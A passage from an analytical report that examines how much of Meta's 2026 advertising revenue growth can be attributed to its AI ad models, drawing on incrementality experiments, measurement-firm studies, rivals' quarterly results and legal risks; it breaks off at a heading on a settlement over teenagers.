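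Meta does not appear to have said whether it assigned businesses to the assistant at random. It compared them with "similar" businesses, which suggests that it did not, at least for spending. In a random experiment, Meta would normally compare businesses that had access to the assistant with a control group that did not. Researchers look for similar businesses when companies have decided for themselves whether to use a product.

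Businesses that choose to use an advertising assistant probably differ from those that don't. For example, a shop about to open a second branch has more reason to ask for advertising advice than one that isn't planning to grow, and it is also more likely to increase its advertising budget, whether or not the advice is good.

The next table shows how this could produce the whole gap even if the assistant had no effect. It uses 100 invented businesses with the same size, industry and past spending. Forty plan to expand and will raise their ad spending by 25%, while the other 60 will not change theirs.

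| | Planning to expand | Not planning to expand | Average change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | 28 | 18 | +15.2% |
| Do not use it | 12 | 42 | +5.6% |

The users spend about 9% more than the non-users (1.152 ÷ 1.056 ≈ 1.09), because more of them were planning to expand. Matching the businesses by size, industry and past spending would not remove the difference, because Meta cannot observe their plans directly.

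Self-selection could explain the gain in conversions too. Businesses with a capable marketing manager may be quicker to try new tools and better at improving their ads. Others may turn to the assistant after a bad month and then recover on their own. If using the assistant led businesses to switch on Advantage+, some of the gain would be due to that product.

"At the same cost" is also ambiguous. If it means the same cost per conversion, 5% more conversions would mean 5% more spending, so more than half of the 9% increase in spending would correspond to additional sales. If it means the same total spending, the cost per conversion fell by nearly 5%, and the 9% increase must come from a different comparison.

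Meta could settle the matter by inviting a random half of its advertisers to use the assistant and then comparing all the invited advertisers with the rest. Including those that ignored the invitation would shrink the measured effect but keep the two groups comparable. If Meta has already run such an experiment, the 5% and 9% figures deserve much more weight.

### How much of the growth the ad models could explain

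Meta has not said how much of its revenue growth came from AI. In July, Zuckerberg argued that faster revenue growth meant Meta's AI investments were paying off (Adams, 2026, *Meta touts industry-leading ad revenue growth, but AI unease rises*). But revenue can also grow faster because of exchange rates or a stronger economy.

The GEM figures allow a rough upper limit for the contribution of better ad selection. The following is a calculation, not a number that Meta has published. It assumes that the 18.9% gain in conversions arose entirely in the past year, that it applies to all of Meta's ads, and that advertisers kept paying the same amount per conversion:

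**Revenue from the lift = ad revenue − ad revenue ÷ (1 + lift)**

Without the 18.9% lift, ad revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been $53.04 billion ($63.06 billion ÷ 1.189). Better ad selection would therefore have added about $10.0 billion, or 77% of the $12.98 billion increase from a year earlier.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The revenue lift in the next table is the percentage by which the ad models raised Meta's revenue under each assumption.

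| Assumption | Revenue lift | Revenue added | Share of ad revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9% more conversions at the same cost each | 18.9% | $10.0bn | 77% |
| 18.9% more conversions, but each costs 5% less | 13.0% | $7.2bn | 56% |
| Only half of the 18.9% arose in the past year | 9.5% | $5.4bn | 42% |
| 15.7% more conversions on Facebook, which earns half of ad revenue, and no gain elsewhere | 7.9% | $4.6bn | 35% |
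| 5% more conversions, roughly the gain for "targeted users" on Facebook and Instagram | 5.0% | $3.0bn | 23% |
| 1.6% more conversions, the gain for off-site conversions | 1.6% | $1.0bn | 8% |
| 18.9% more conversions, but advertisers do not increase their budgets | 0% | $0 | 0% |

In the last row, Meta gains nothing because advertisers with fixed budgets pay the same amount for more sales. Many probably raise their budgets eventually, but a business with limited stock or cash may not.

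Online commerce led the growth in advertising, and online shops usually want people to buy on their own websites. The off-site figure of 1.6% may therefore be closer to what matters for these advertisers than the 18.9%. GEM could still have improved off-site conversions by much more than 1.6% in total, if the "additional" gains come on top of the larger figure.

If they do, the estimate is higher, because a 5% gain combined with the 18.9% would add about $12.5 billion to ad revenue, or 97% of its growth. Without the improvements, ad revenue would then have grown less than 1%, even though Meta showed 10% more ads in a stronger economy.

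The 18.9% alone is hard to reconcile with the 14% rise in the average price per ad. If the ad models had raised revenue per impression by 18.9%, the price would have fallen about 4% without them. Growth in cheaper ads on Reels and in poorer countries could have lowered the average that much, but the stronger economy should have raised it.

None of these estimates includes revenue from the extra time people spent in the apps, which was partly due to the recommendation systems. Ads per person rose about 7%. If recommendations had caused all of that increase and GEM had also raised revenue per ad by 18.9%, together they would have raised ad revenue by 27%, more than it actually grew. Under those assumptions, ad revenue would have fallen about 1% without AI, even though 3% more people were using the apps. At least one of the assumptions must be too generous.

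Meta's quarterly results also suggest that the gain on Facebook did not bring a matching increase in revenue. At constant exchange rates, ad revenue growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026, the same quarter as the reported 15.7% lift in conversions. Growth in the price per ad accelerated by about three percentage points, which is modest compared with that lift, even considering that Facebook is only part of the business. Advertisers may have kept much of the benefit as cheaper conversions, or Meta may have built up the gain over several earlier quarters.

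An estimate from the middle of the table is easier to reconcile with Meta's accounts than the upper limit. If the ad models raised revenue by 9.5%, the price per ad would still have risen about 4% without them. The stronger economy and slower growth in ad slots could plausibly explain that 4% rise.

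## Independent experiments on whether the ads work

Meta's conversion figures include purchases people would have made without seeing an ad, but advertisers gain only from incremental sales, the ones the ads caused. Academics and measurement firms have run experiments to isolate those sales. Few of the academic studies are fully independent, because most used Meta's data and had Meta employees as coauthors.

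### Credited sales and incremental sales

Suppose a shop randomly splits 20,000 people into two equal groups and shows ads to only one. In the group that sees the ads, 100 people buy something, compared with 70 in the other group. Meta might credit the ads with all 100 sales, but they caused only 30.

The difference can turn an apparent profit into a loss. In this example, the campaign costs $1,000, the average order is $50, and the shop keeps 40% of its revenue after paying for the goods.

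| | Credited to the ads | Caused by the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 30 |
| Advertising cost per sale | $10.00 | $33.33 |
| Revenue per dollar of advertising | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| Profit after advertising | $1,000 | −$400 |

TikTok's researchers found the same kind of gap when their company advertised for new users. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, report that the number of new users credited to paid ads consistently exceeded the number that experiments showed the ads had brought in. They measure the gap as follows:

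**Cannibalization rate = 1 − incremental conversions ÷ credited conversions**

The shop's rate is 70%. At TikTok, the rate fell by about 15 percentage points after the company used corrected figures to adjust its budgets.

Meta's method of choosing ads could widen the gap. Its auction uses the estimated chance that a person will buy after seeing an ad, which is different from how much the ad raises the person's chance of buying. The numbers in the next table are invented.

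| | Chance of buying with the ad | Chance without it | Effect of the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.2 points |
| Stranger | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8 points |

A system that looks for likely buyers would show the ad to the regular customer, although it has four times as much effect on the stranger. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a systematic fault of targeting by predicted response. At LinkedIn, where Wei, Bencina and colleagues work, a system that targeted people by estimated effect raised the main measure of long-term value by 7.2%.

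### How a lift test works

Meta gives advertisers a free tool, Conversion Lift, for measuring incremental sales. It randomly divides the target audience into a test group, which can see the ads, and a control group, which cannot. The campaign enters the auctions for both groups. When its ad wins a slot for someone in the control group, Meta shows the runner-up ad instead.

This makes the comparison fair even though Meta's models choose who sees the ads, because they choose in the same way for both groups. Some people in the test group never see the ad. In the median experiment in *Close Enough?*, 77% of the test group saw it. If the purchase rate in that test group were 0.077 percentage points higher than in the control group, the effect on the people who saw the ad would be 0.1 points (0.077 ÷ 0.77).

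*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* checked whether the two groups are alike by comparing 86 characteristics in each of 3,204 lift tests from spring 2025, including 72 numbers that Meta's ad models use to represent a person. About 5% of the differences were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce. Four of the five authors worked for Meta, one of them part-time, and outsiders can't repeat the check without Meta's data.

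A randomized experiment can still give wrong results if conversions are miscounted. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed a bug that had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures from its experiments for about a year.

### What happens without an experiment

Advertisers that don't run experiments often compare people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. In *Close Enough?*, Brett Gordon and Florian Zettelmeyer of Northwestern University and Robert Moakler of Meta tested this method on 663 large American experiments from November 2019 to March 2020. They ignored the control groups and tried to recover the experimental results using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user.

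They tried matching, which compares people who had a similar chance of seeing the ad, and double machine learning, which also predicts how likely each person was to buy. The table gives the median lift among people who saw the ads.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding a product to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
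| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, even the better method gave a median lift almost five times too high. People who see an ad differ from those who don't in ways that Meta's stored data do not fully capture, such as which other advertisers were bidding when they opened the app. The researchers doubt that advertisers or measurement firms, which normally have less data, could do better.

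A 5% lift means that for every 105 purchases by people who saw the ads, about 100 would have happened anyway. The ads can still be profitable if they are cheap enough. The sample covers only campaigns with at least a million people in the test group, from advertisers that chose to experiment, so the typical small advertiser's lift could be higher or lower.

### How much revenue the ads bring in

In *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023) give the broadest estimate of advertisers' returns. For one week in April 2022, they withheld ads from a small random share of the audience for more than 700,000 campaigns, which over 200,000 American advertisers ran to increase online purchases. On average, each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue that the advertiser would not otherwise have had.

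If a dollar of advertising brings in $3.31 of revenue, the advertiser has to keep at least 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, after the cost of the goods, to break even on the ads. Clothing brands often keep more than that, and electronics shops often keep less. A week-long test can also count purchases that the ads only brought forward by a few days, and it can miss later purchases and those in physical shops.

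Returns also varied widely around the average. They were 22% to 122% higher for advertisers with above-median experience, depending on the measure of experience, such as past spending or the number of earlier campaigns. The relationship held only for advertisers that kept updating their campaigns, so some of the return probably came from the advertiser's skill rather than Meta's algorithms.

Four of the seven authors were Meta employees who owned its stock. The other three, including the economist Steven Tadelis of the University of California, Berkeley, were paid for part of their work under a contract between Meta and the consultancy Analysis Group. The working paper is also inconsistent on some secondary results, giving the increase in the number of customers as 13% in the introduction and 30% in the results.

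Meta has since repeated the study. The return on American advertising reached $3.71 per dollar in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta leans more heavily in to AI* (2024). The latest version, which Meta ran on more than a million campaigns in April 2026, found a return of $4.13 per dollar, according to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026). Meta presented the 25% increase since 2022 as evidence that AI had improved its ads.

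The return rose 11% between 2024 and 2026, or about 5.5% a year. The average price per ad rose about 25% over roughly the same two years, so incremental revenue per impression would have risen about 39% (1.25 × 1.11). If that is right, advertisers as a group were getting more for the higher prices. But the price increase is worldwide, while the 2024 return covers only the United States, and a stronger economy or a different mix of advertisers could also have raised the return.

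Meta's *Over Half a Trillion Dollars, 3.4 Million U.S. Jobs* (2025) reported a return of $4.52 for advertisers using the company's new AI tools, 22% above the average. The method randomly assigns users to see ads or not, but advertisers choose whether to use the tools, so self-selection could explain the difference, as it could for the AI business assistant.

### Whether better prediction finds new customers

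In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) provide the best public evidence that Meta's targeting does more than find people who are already about to buy. Finding those people could by itself increase the sales credited to Meta's ads. The researchers studied what happens when Meta can no longer use purchases on advertisers' websites to decide who sees an ad. Apple had recently made this kind of tracking harder by letting iPhone users refuse it.

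The researchers ran two experiments on each of 70,909 campaigns during one week in the fall of 2021. In the first, Meta used 5% of the campaign's audience and budget to look for likely buyers, as usual. In the second, it used another 5% to look for people likely to click. A random tenth of each group was not shown the campaign's ads, so the researchers could measure how many customers the ads added under each approach.

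| | Looking for buyers | Looking for clickers |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost per incremental customer | $38.16 | $49.93 |
| Incremental customers per $1,000 | 26.2 | 20.0 |

Aiming ads at likely clickers instead of likely buyers raised the median cost of an incremental customer by 31%. The increase would have been small if the system had mainly found people who were going to buy anyway. Ads aimed at likely buyers also brought in more long-term customers per dollar, judging by purchases six months later. Small advertisers stood to lose the most from switching to likely clickers.

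The cost per incremental customer varied widely, from less than $5.86 in the cheapest tenth of campaigns to more than $241.95 in the most expensive tenth. Few online shops could recover the higher amount from a single order. These figures exclude campaigns with too few sales for Meta's system to work as intended, and costs were higher when the researchers included those campaigns.

The sample is unusually representative because Meta enrolled advertisers unless they opted out, and 94% of those who saw the notice stayed in. Wernerfelt and Moakler worked at Meta during the research, while Anna Tuchman and Bradley Shapiro had no material financial interest in the company. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but could not block it over its findings.

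The experiment compared two goals for the same ad system, so it does not measure the benefit of switching to a more accurate model. It also changed only a small part of each campaign, so it does not show how auction prices would change if all advertisers lost the same data at once.

### Comparing one ad with another

Advertisers also use Meta's A/B tests to choose between versions of an ad. Meta randomly assigns which version each person is eligible to see, but its delivery system determines who sees it. The two versions can therefore reach different kinds of people, which Braun and Schwartz (2024) call "divergent delivery" in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

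For example, suppose two ads are equally persuasive. Frequent online shoppers buy 2% of the time after seeing either ad, and other people buy 0.5% of the time. If 80% of the first ad's audience are frequent shoppers, its conversion rate is 1.7%. If only 40% of the second ad's audience are, its rate is 1.1%. The first ad appears 55% better entirely because of its audience.

Michael Braun of Southern Methodist University and Eric Schwartz of the University of Michigan showed the problem in their own test on a major ad platform. The test covered 14 ads and 96,150 people over three weeks, according to Science Says, a site that summarizes marketing research.

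*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, written largely by Meta employees, then found the same pattern in 181,890 A/B tests. The audiences differed by more than a commonly used threshold in 22% of comparisons, compared with 0.16% in lift tests. The researchers argue that this divergence is intentional and useful, because an advertiser needs to know how an ad will perform with the audience Meta will find for it. They found no imbalance when both versions had identical settings and the advertiser limited Meta's choices, but only three tests in their main sample met those conditions.

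The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz object mainly to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments. The more serious limitation for judging Meta's business is that these A/B tests have no group without ads and count only sales credited to the ads. An ad may win only because it reached more people who were already going to buy.

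### Automated campaigns

Most of the more recent experiments come from companies that sell measurement services and benefit when advertisers doubt Meta's own figures. One of them, Haus, turns off a client's ads in some regions and compares total sales there with sales elsewhere. This method can count sales on Amazon and in physical shops, which Meta's tracking often misses.

Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) covers 640 experiments on Meta ads since the start of 2024. In tests of a client's whole Meta account, the ads raised the client's main measure of success, such as total revenue or new customers, by an average of 19%. If lift is defined in the usual way, as the increase over the result without ads, stopping the ads would reduce that measure by 16% (19 ÷ 119), rather than by nearly a fifth, as Haus concluded. The clients spent an average of $14 million a year on Meta, so the result doesn't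 describe a typical small business.

Haus also found that when Meta counted only purchases within seven days of a click, it reported on average 15% fewer sales than the ads had caused. This count misses people who see an ad, don't click on it, and buy the product later.

In direct experimental comparisons, Advantage+, Meta's automated campaigns, had a 12% lower incremental return on average than campaigns that advertisers managed manually, and manual campaigns did better for 58% of brands. Advantage+ had been 9% ahead halfway through the experiments, but manual campaigns produced more of their sales later. Meta's own reports, by contrast, showed a 2.4% higher return on Advantage+ than on manual campaigns.

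The brands also spent 18% less per day on Advantage+. The first dollars of an advertising budget usually bring the best returns, so equal spending might have made Advantage+ look worse. In AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)*, Haus's chief strategy officer, Olivia Kory, suggested that Advantage+ might be so good at finding buyers that it was reaching people who had already decided to buy. She added that later changes to Andromeda, Meta's ad retrieval system, might have improved the results.

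Another measurement firm, Fospha, reached a much more favorable conclusion. It found that brands using Advantage+ had a 41% higher return than those managing campaigns manually, according to Campaign India's *Meta’s AI-led advertising growth accelerates in 2026*. Fospha appears to have compared brands that had chosen different methods, so Haus's experiments are better evidence of automation's own effect.

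### Paying for incremental sales

Meta's incremental attribution setting is meant to avoid the problem Kory described. Meta trained the model behind it on the results of its lift tests, according to Haus' *Meta’s Attribution Overhaul*.

Haus has compared the setting with Meta's standard one. For each test it divides the incremental return under the new setting by the return under the standard one, so a ratio above 1 favors the new setting. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) gives these averages:

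| Period | Average ratio | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1.10 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.43 |

The later result is close to Meta's own figure of 24% more incremental conversions. It also implies that advertisers using the standard setting had been spending a good deal of money on people who would have converted anyway.

It is less clear whether the setting itself improved. The first year's interval includes 1, so the setting might have been no worse than the standard one even then. The second year's tests also included a larger share of brands that sell only directly to consumers, which had the best results, with an average ratio of 1.38, compared with 1.02 for brands that also sold through other channels. Results improved for some brands that repeated the test and got worse for others.

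### What is known about the 2026 models

The academic experiments on advertisers' returns took place between 2019 and 2022, before Meta introduced GEM and most of its other current ad models. They show that Meta's ads caused sales and that the average return was high enough for many businesses to profit, but they cannot show whether the 2026 models increased that return. The later studies don't show this either, because Haus's experiments compare campaign settings and Meta's April 2026 study has no group that saw ads chosen by older models.

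Agencies have begun publishing results from their clients' accounts, although they sell advertising services and rarely have a control group. In *Meta's 2026 Ads Rebuild*, Benini (2026) examined 21 online retailers' accounts at the agency Nest Commerce, with about £2 million of spending. In the first five weeks of the fourth quarter, overall cost per sale was about the same as in the previous 39 days, but it fell 6% in automated campaigns and rose 15% in manual ones.

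Benini thinks better retrieval could explain the pattern, but acknowledges that nobody can isolate one change from everything else in an account. The automated campaigns may also have been credited with customers whom the manual ones would have reached. Meta says Andromeda's improvements raised conversions on Facebook by 1.4% in the third quarter, an effect far too small to detect reliably in 21 accounts.

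A convincing test would need four groups, one with ads and one without for each of the old and new models. The invented numbers below show why the groups without ads matter. In each case, the new model raises credited sales by 19%, about the same as Meta's largest reported gain for GEM.

| | Credited sales | Sales in an equal group without ads | Caused by the ads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 70 | 30 | None |
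| New model finds people who are easier to persuade | 119 | 80 | 39 | +30% |
| New model finds people who are already likely to buy | 119 | 89 | 30 | 0% |

Wernerfelt and colleagues used this four-group design to compare buyers with clickers. Meta could presumably use it to test GEM, but has not published such a test.

### Why advertisers keep spending

Advertisers keep increasing their spending with Meta, but this doesn't prove that the ads work. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) says that most firms either do not or cannot measure the effects of their ads by experiment. They rely on ordinary business data, which can make ineffective ads look profitable. Experiments can also lose a firm sales, because it has to withhold ads from a control group.

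Small firms often have too few sales to run a useful test, because random variation can hide a real effect. A shop would need about 6,400 purchases in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% lift.

Continued spending is still some evidence that the ads work. Tadelis and colleagues found that the more engaged and sophisticated advertisers had the highest returns and were more likely to still be advertising months later. A business that consistently loses money on ads will also eventually run short of cash, even if it never identifies the reason. Large advertisers can afford experiments, so their decision to keep spending is stronger evidence. But Wernerfelt and colleagues note that only a small fraction of advertisers had ever used Meta's tool for running experiments.

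## Rivals' results and the advertising market

Businesses that advertise with Meta can also buy ads from Google, Amazon and several smaller companies. Meta's ad revenue grew about 26% in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as fast as Google's or Amazon's, so a shared cause such as a strong economy probably doesn't fully explain Meta's growth.

### Advertising growth at other companies

The table compares each company's growth with the same quarter of 2025.

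| Seller | Growth | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 54% | Ads on Reddit |
| Meta | 26% | Ads on all Meta's apps |
| Google Search | 12% | Ads on Search and services such as Gmail and Maps |
| Pinterest | 12% | All revenue, which is nearly all advertising |
| Amazon | 11% | Ads on its store, on Prime Video and elsewhere |
| YouTube | 9% | Ads on YouTube, without subscriptions |
| Snap | 4% | Ads on Snapchat, without subscriptions |

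Google Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta's ad revenue was almost the same, at $63.06 billion. A year earlier, Google Search was ahead by about $6.5 billion. YouTube's ad revenue grew more slowly than Search revenue, Cobb (2026) reported in *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*.

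Google also places ads on other companies' websites and apps. Including those, its ad revenue rose 11%, from $74.18 billion to $82.01 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Google paid $16.37 billion of this to the sites that carry its ads and to companies that send it searches. The remaining $65.65 billion was also up 11% from a year earlier, so counting these payments as revenue doesn't explain why Meta grew faster.

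Amazon's 11% growth is unusually low because of Prime Day, its annual sale for subscribers, which it held in July in 2025 but moved to June in most large countries in 2026. Amazon (2026) estimated that the move reduced its total sales growth by about four percentage points. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*, reported that ad revenue had grown 26% in the second quarter and, excluding changes in exchange rates, 22% in each of the four quarters before that. Adding the second and third quarters cancels the effect of the move, because each year's total then includes one Prime Day. On that basis, Amazon's ad revenue grew 18%, from $33.40 billion to $39.45 billion, which is still well below Meta's rate.

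Reddit's ad revenue grew much faster than Meta's but is far smaller. It rose 54% to $847 million, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). That increase of about $300 million would have raised Meta's ad revenue by only 0.6%. Meta added $12.98 billion, a third more than Google and Amazon combined.

Snap's total revenue rose 14% to $1.72 billion (Telecompaper, *Snap moves to net profit in Q3*, 2026), but its ad revenue rose only 4%. TikTok, the closest competitor to Meta's Reels, does not publish its quarterly ad revenue.

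### Keeping share and gaining share

A company that grows exactly as fast as its market keeps the same share of it. Any growth beyond that comes from gaining share:

**Growth from keeping share = Meta's ad revenue a year earlier × market growth rate**

**Growth from gaining share = Meta's actual growth − growth from keeping share**

The combined advertising revenue of Meta, Google and Amazon grew 16%, from $141.96 billion to $164.71 billion. If these three companies are treated as the whole market, Meta would have added $8.0 billion by keeping its 35% share and gained the other $5.0 billion by increasing its share to 38%.

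This calculation understates Meta's lead. Meta accounts for more than a third of the three companies' revenue, so its own rapid growth raises the average it is compared with. Comparing Meta with Google and Amazon alone avoids the problem.

The advertising market also includes television, newspaper and billboard ads, which generally grow more slowly than online ads. The last two rows of the table use an assumed growth rate for all advertising, not a forecast, to show how the result would change.

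| Comparison | Growth rate | Meta's growth at that rate | Meta's additional growth | Additional growth as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Google and Amazon | 16.0% | $8.0bn | $5.0bn | 38% |
| Google and Amazon, with Amazon at 18% | 12.0% | $6.0bn | $7.0bn | 54% |
| Google and Amazon as reported | 10.6% | $5.3bn | $7.7bn | 59% |
| All advertising, if it grew 8% | 8.0% | $4.0bn | $9.0bn | 69% |
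| All advertising, if it grew 5% | 5.0% | $2.5bn | $10.5bn | 81% |

The second row is probably the fairest comparison with online rivals because it corrects for Prime Day. It suggests that slightly more than half of Meta's growth was in excess of theirs.

The additional $7.0 billion did not necessarily come from Google or Amazon. A new online shop that spends its first advertising dollar on Instagram increases Meta's share without taking revenue from another ad seller. The $7.0 billion is also not an estimate of what AI contributed. AI may have produced some of the growth that Meta shared with Google and Amazon, since they also use it to choose ads, and Meta may have gained share for reasons unrelated to AI.

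### A stronger economy

A stronger economy should raise revenue at many of these companies at once, so it could well explain why Google, Amazon and Pinterest all grew by more than 10%. It explains Meta's lead over them less well, particularly since their growth slowed in the third quarter while Meta's hardly changed.

In the next table, Google's second-quarter rates come from the remarks of Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Pinterest's rate comes from StockStory's *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) Beats Q2 CY2026 Sales Expectations But Stock Drops* (2026), and Snap's comes from AdNews' *Snap reports 'better momentum' in advertising* (2026). The table leaves out Amazon because of Prime Day.

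| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, advertising | 27% | 26% | −1 point |
| Google Search | 17% | 12% | −5 points |
| YouTube, advertising | 13% | 9% | −4 points |
| Pinterest, total revenue | 18% | 12% | −6 points |
| Snap, total revenue | 19% | 14% | −5 points |

Exchange rates probably account for about one point of each slowdown, as they did at Meta. The rest suggests that demand for advertising weakened somewhat over the summer. Meta's lead over Google Search widened from 10 points to 14 only because Google slowed down.

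The economy doesn't affect all advertisers equally, however. Snap said that makers of everyday consumer goods had cut their spending because of economic pressure in the United States and the Middle East, according to Sostav.ru's *Рекламная выручка Snap выросла на 4% на фоне снижения бюджетов брендов* (2026). These companies mostly buy brand advertising, which aims to make a product familiar rather than sell it immediately. Online commerce led Meta's growth. If online shops were doing well while consumer goods makers were not, Meta could have outgrown Snap partly because of its mix of advertisers.

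Pinterest's results also varied by region. Engage's *Pinterest cresce del 12% nel Q3 2026* (2026) reported that European revenue was flat at $193 million and revenue per European user fell 7%. Pinterest depends much more on online shopping than Snap does, so a boom in online commerce should have helped it more than these numbers suggest.

### The World Cup and the US elections

The men's soccer World Cup ran from June 11 to July 19, 2026, so about half of it fell in each of the second and third quarters. There was no men's World Cup in 2025. Sponsors and other large brands spend heavily during the tournament, which should have helped YouTube and Snap as well as Meta.

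Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said World Cup spending had contributed to revenue in the second quarter. In the third quarter, Snap's brand advertising fell and YouTube's growth slowed by four percentage points. Advertisers may have spent most of their World Cup budgets before and during the opening matches. That would help explain the slowdown at Meta's rivals, but it would make the tournament a poor explanation for Meta's growth from July to September. Meta also expects to grow at a similar rate in the fourth quarter, when there is no World Cup.

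Spending on the US midterm elections can't have contributed much to Meta's growth outside the US and Canada, where revenue rose about 21%, nearly twice as fast as Google's worldwide ad revenue. Election spending should have raised revenue mainly in the United States, and more in October than in the summer, because campaigns spend most heavily in the final weeks before the November 3 vote. Meta did grow faster in North America than elsewhere, but that lead was already large in the second quarter, before the busiest part of the campaign.

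Political ad spending is also small for a company of Meta's size. An extra $1 billion spent with Meta during the quarter would have added two percentage points to its growth.

### More video and more ad slots

YouTube's ad revenue grew 9%, more slowly than that of Google Search, where people mostly read. Meta's ad revenue grew almost three times as fast as YouTube's. YouTube also sells ad-free subscriptions, so some of what it earns from additional viewing does not count as advertising. Even allowing for this, a general shift toward video would not explain the gap between Meta and YouTube, because it should have made YouTube grow quickly too.

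Meta may instead have attracted more viewing than its competitors did. Time on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage, and better recommendations may have contributed. Some of the extra time may have come from people using YouTube or TikTok less.

A company can also increase revenue by showing more ads, but if it adds slots faster than demand grows, the average price should fall. This seems to have happened at Pinterest. Sostav.ru's *Pinterest нарастил количество рекламных показов на 17%* (2026) reported in November that Pinterest's ads had become cheaper as impressions rose 17%. If that figure covers the same quarter as the 12% rise in revenue, the average price fell about 4% (1.12 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 0.96).

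Some of the decline in Pinterest's ad prices may reflect growth in countries where ads cost less. Pinterest gained 21 million monthly users from the second quarter to the third, reaching 661 million, and 17 million of the new users were outside the US, Canada and Europe (Hutchinson, 2026, *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*).

Meta's ad impressions and average price per ad both rose by at least 10%. Additional ad slots contributed to revenue, but they cannot explain the higher prices, so something else must have raised demand.

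Yet a rising price doesn't prove that a business is strong either. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures from Alphabet's quarterly filing for the ads that Google places on partner sites and apps. Their average price rose 14%, the same as Meta's, but impressions fell 14%. Together, these changes imply that revenue fell about 2% (0.86 × 1.14 ≈ 0.98). Google's service for apps was growing while its service for websites was shrinking, so part of the price increase may have come from losing cheap ad slots.

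Reddit's daily audience stalled at 130.3 million while its ad revenue rose by more than half, so it must have earned much more from each user. It may have shown more ads, charged higher prices or both. A young advertising business often has room to increase both for a few years, so Reddit is a poor guide to what Meta could do.

### Better AI

If better ad selection caused Meta's growth, the companies that improved their ad selection the most should have grown fastest, mainly in ads meant to produce sales. Prediction models are more useful for those ads than for ads meant to reach as many people as possible, such as one introducing a new car.

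Snap's results fit the second part of this pattern. The table uses the changes Sostav.ru reported from Snap's release. The last column multiplies the change in purchases by the change in cost per purchase, and the result closely matches Snap's reported revenue growth.

| Snap campaigns aimed at | Purchases | Cost per purchase | Reported revenue | Calculated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases in apps | Doubled | −24% | More than +54% | +52% |
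| Purchases on websites | More than +31% | −15% | +11% | +11% |

Advertisers bought enough additional conversions at the lower price to raise Snap's revenue. Better ad selection is supposed to have this effect, although Snap's figures count all purchases credited to ads, not just those the ads caused. Snap attributes similar gains in the second quarter to its AI-powered campaign tools, but its brand advertising declined enough to hold total ad growth to 4%.

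Snap's website campaigns are the closest match for the online shops that led Meta's growth. Revenue from those campaigns grew 11%, much less than Meta's 26%. Meta can train its models on far more purchases, which could give it an advantage. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Google also has an enormous amount of data and grew no faster than Snap's website campaigns.

Other companies credit AI as well. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, called it "a clear accelerant", according to MediaPost's *Pinterest Focuses On AI Investments In Q2 Earnings Report* (2026). Pinterest's growth slowed to 12% the following quarter. Xinhua reported that Pichai credited AI investments with increasing Google searches, which were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Rijo found that growth in clicks on Google's own ads had slowed to 8%, compared with 11% for the first nine months of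 the year. AI may have increased Google searches more than ad clicks.

Google's average price per click rose 4%, but this can't be compared directly with Meta's 14% increase in price per impression. When a better model leads more people to click, Google records more clicks at about the same price, while Meta records a higher price for each impression. Comparing revenue growth avoids this problem, and Meta's revenue clearly grew faster.

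Ad selection may matter more to Meta's revenue than to Google Search's. Someone who types "running shoes" into Google has already said what they want, while Instagram has to predict it from their past behavior. The same advance in AI could therefore add more revenue at Meta. But YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat also have to predict what people want, and none of them came close to Meta's growth. If AI explains Meta's lead, Meta must have improved its models more than these companies did, or had more advertisers ready to spend when the models improved, and its revenue alone can't show which.

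## Court, regulatory and internal records on the revenue at risk

Revenue figures also can't show how much of that revenue Meta might lose. When Meta reported its third-quarter results, Susan Li warned of further legal and regulatory risks, including more trials over harm to young people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta also faces a $25 billion privacy penalty in New Mexico. Other risks come from European privacy rules, fraudulent ads and heavy reliance on advertisers in China.

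Some of these matters could cost Meta a single large payment, and others could reduce its revenue for years. Meta would pay a $10 billion fine once, but a rule that cut advertising revenue by 5% would cost it about $3.2 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate, or more than $10 billion within a year.

### The settlement over teenagers

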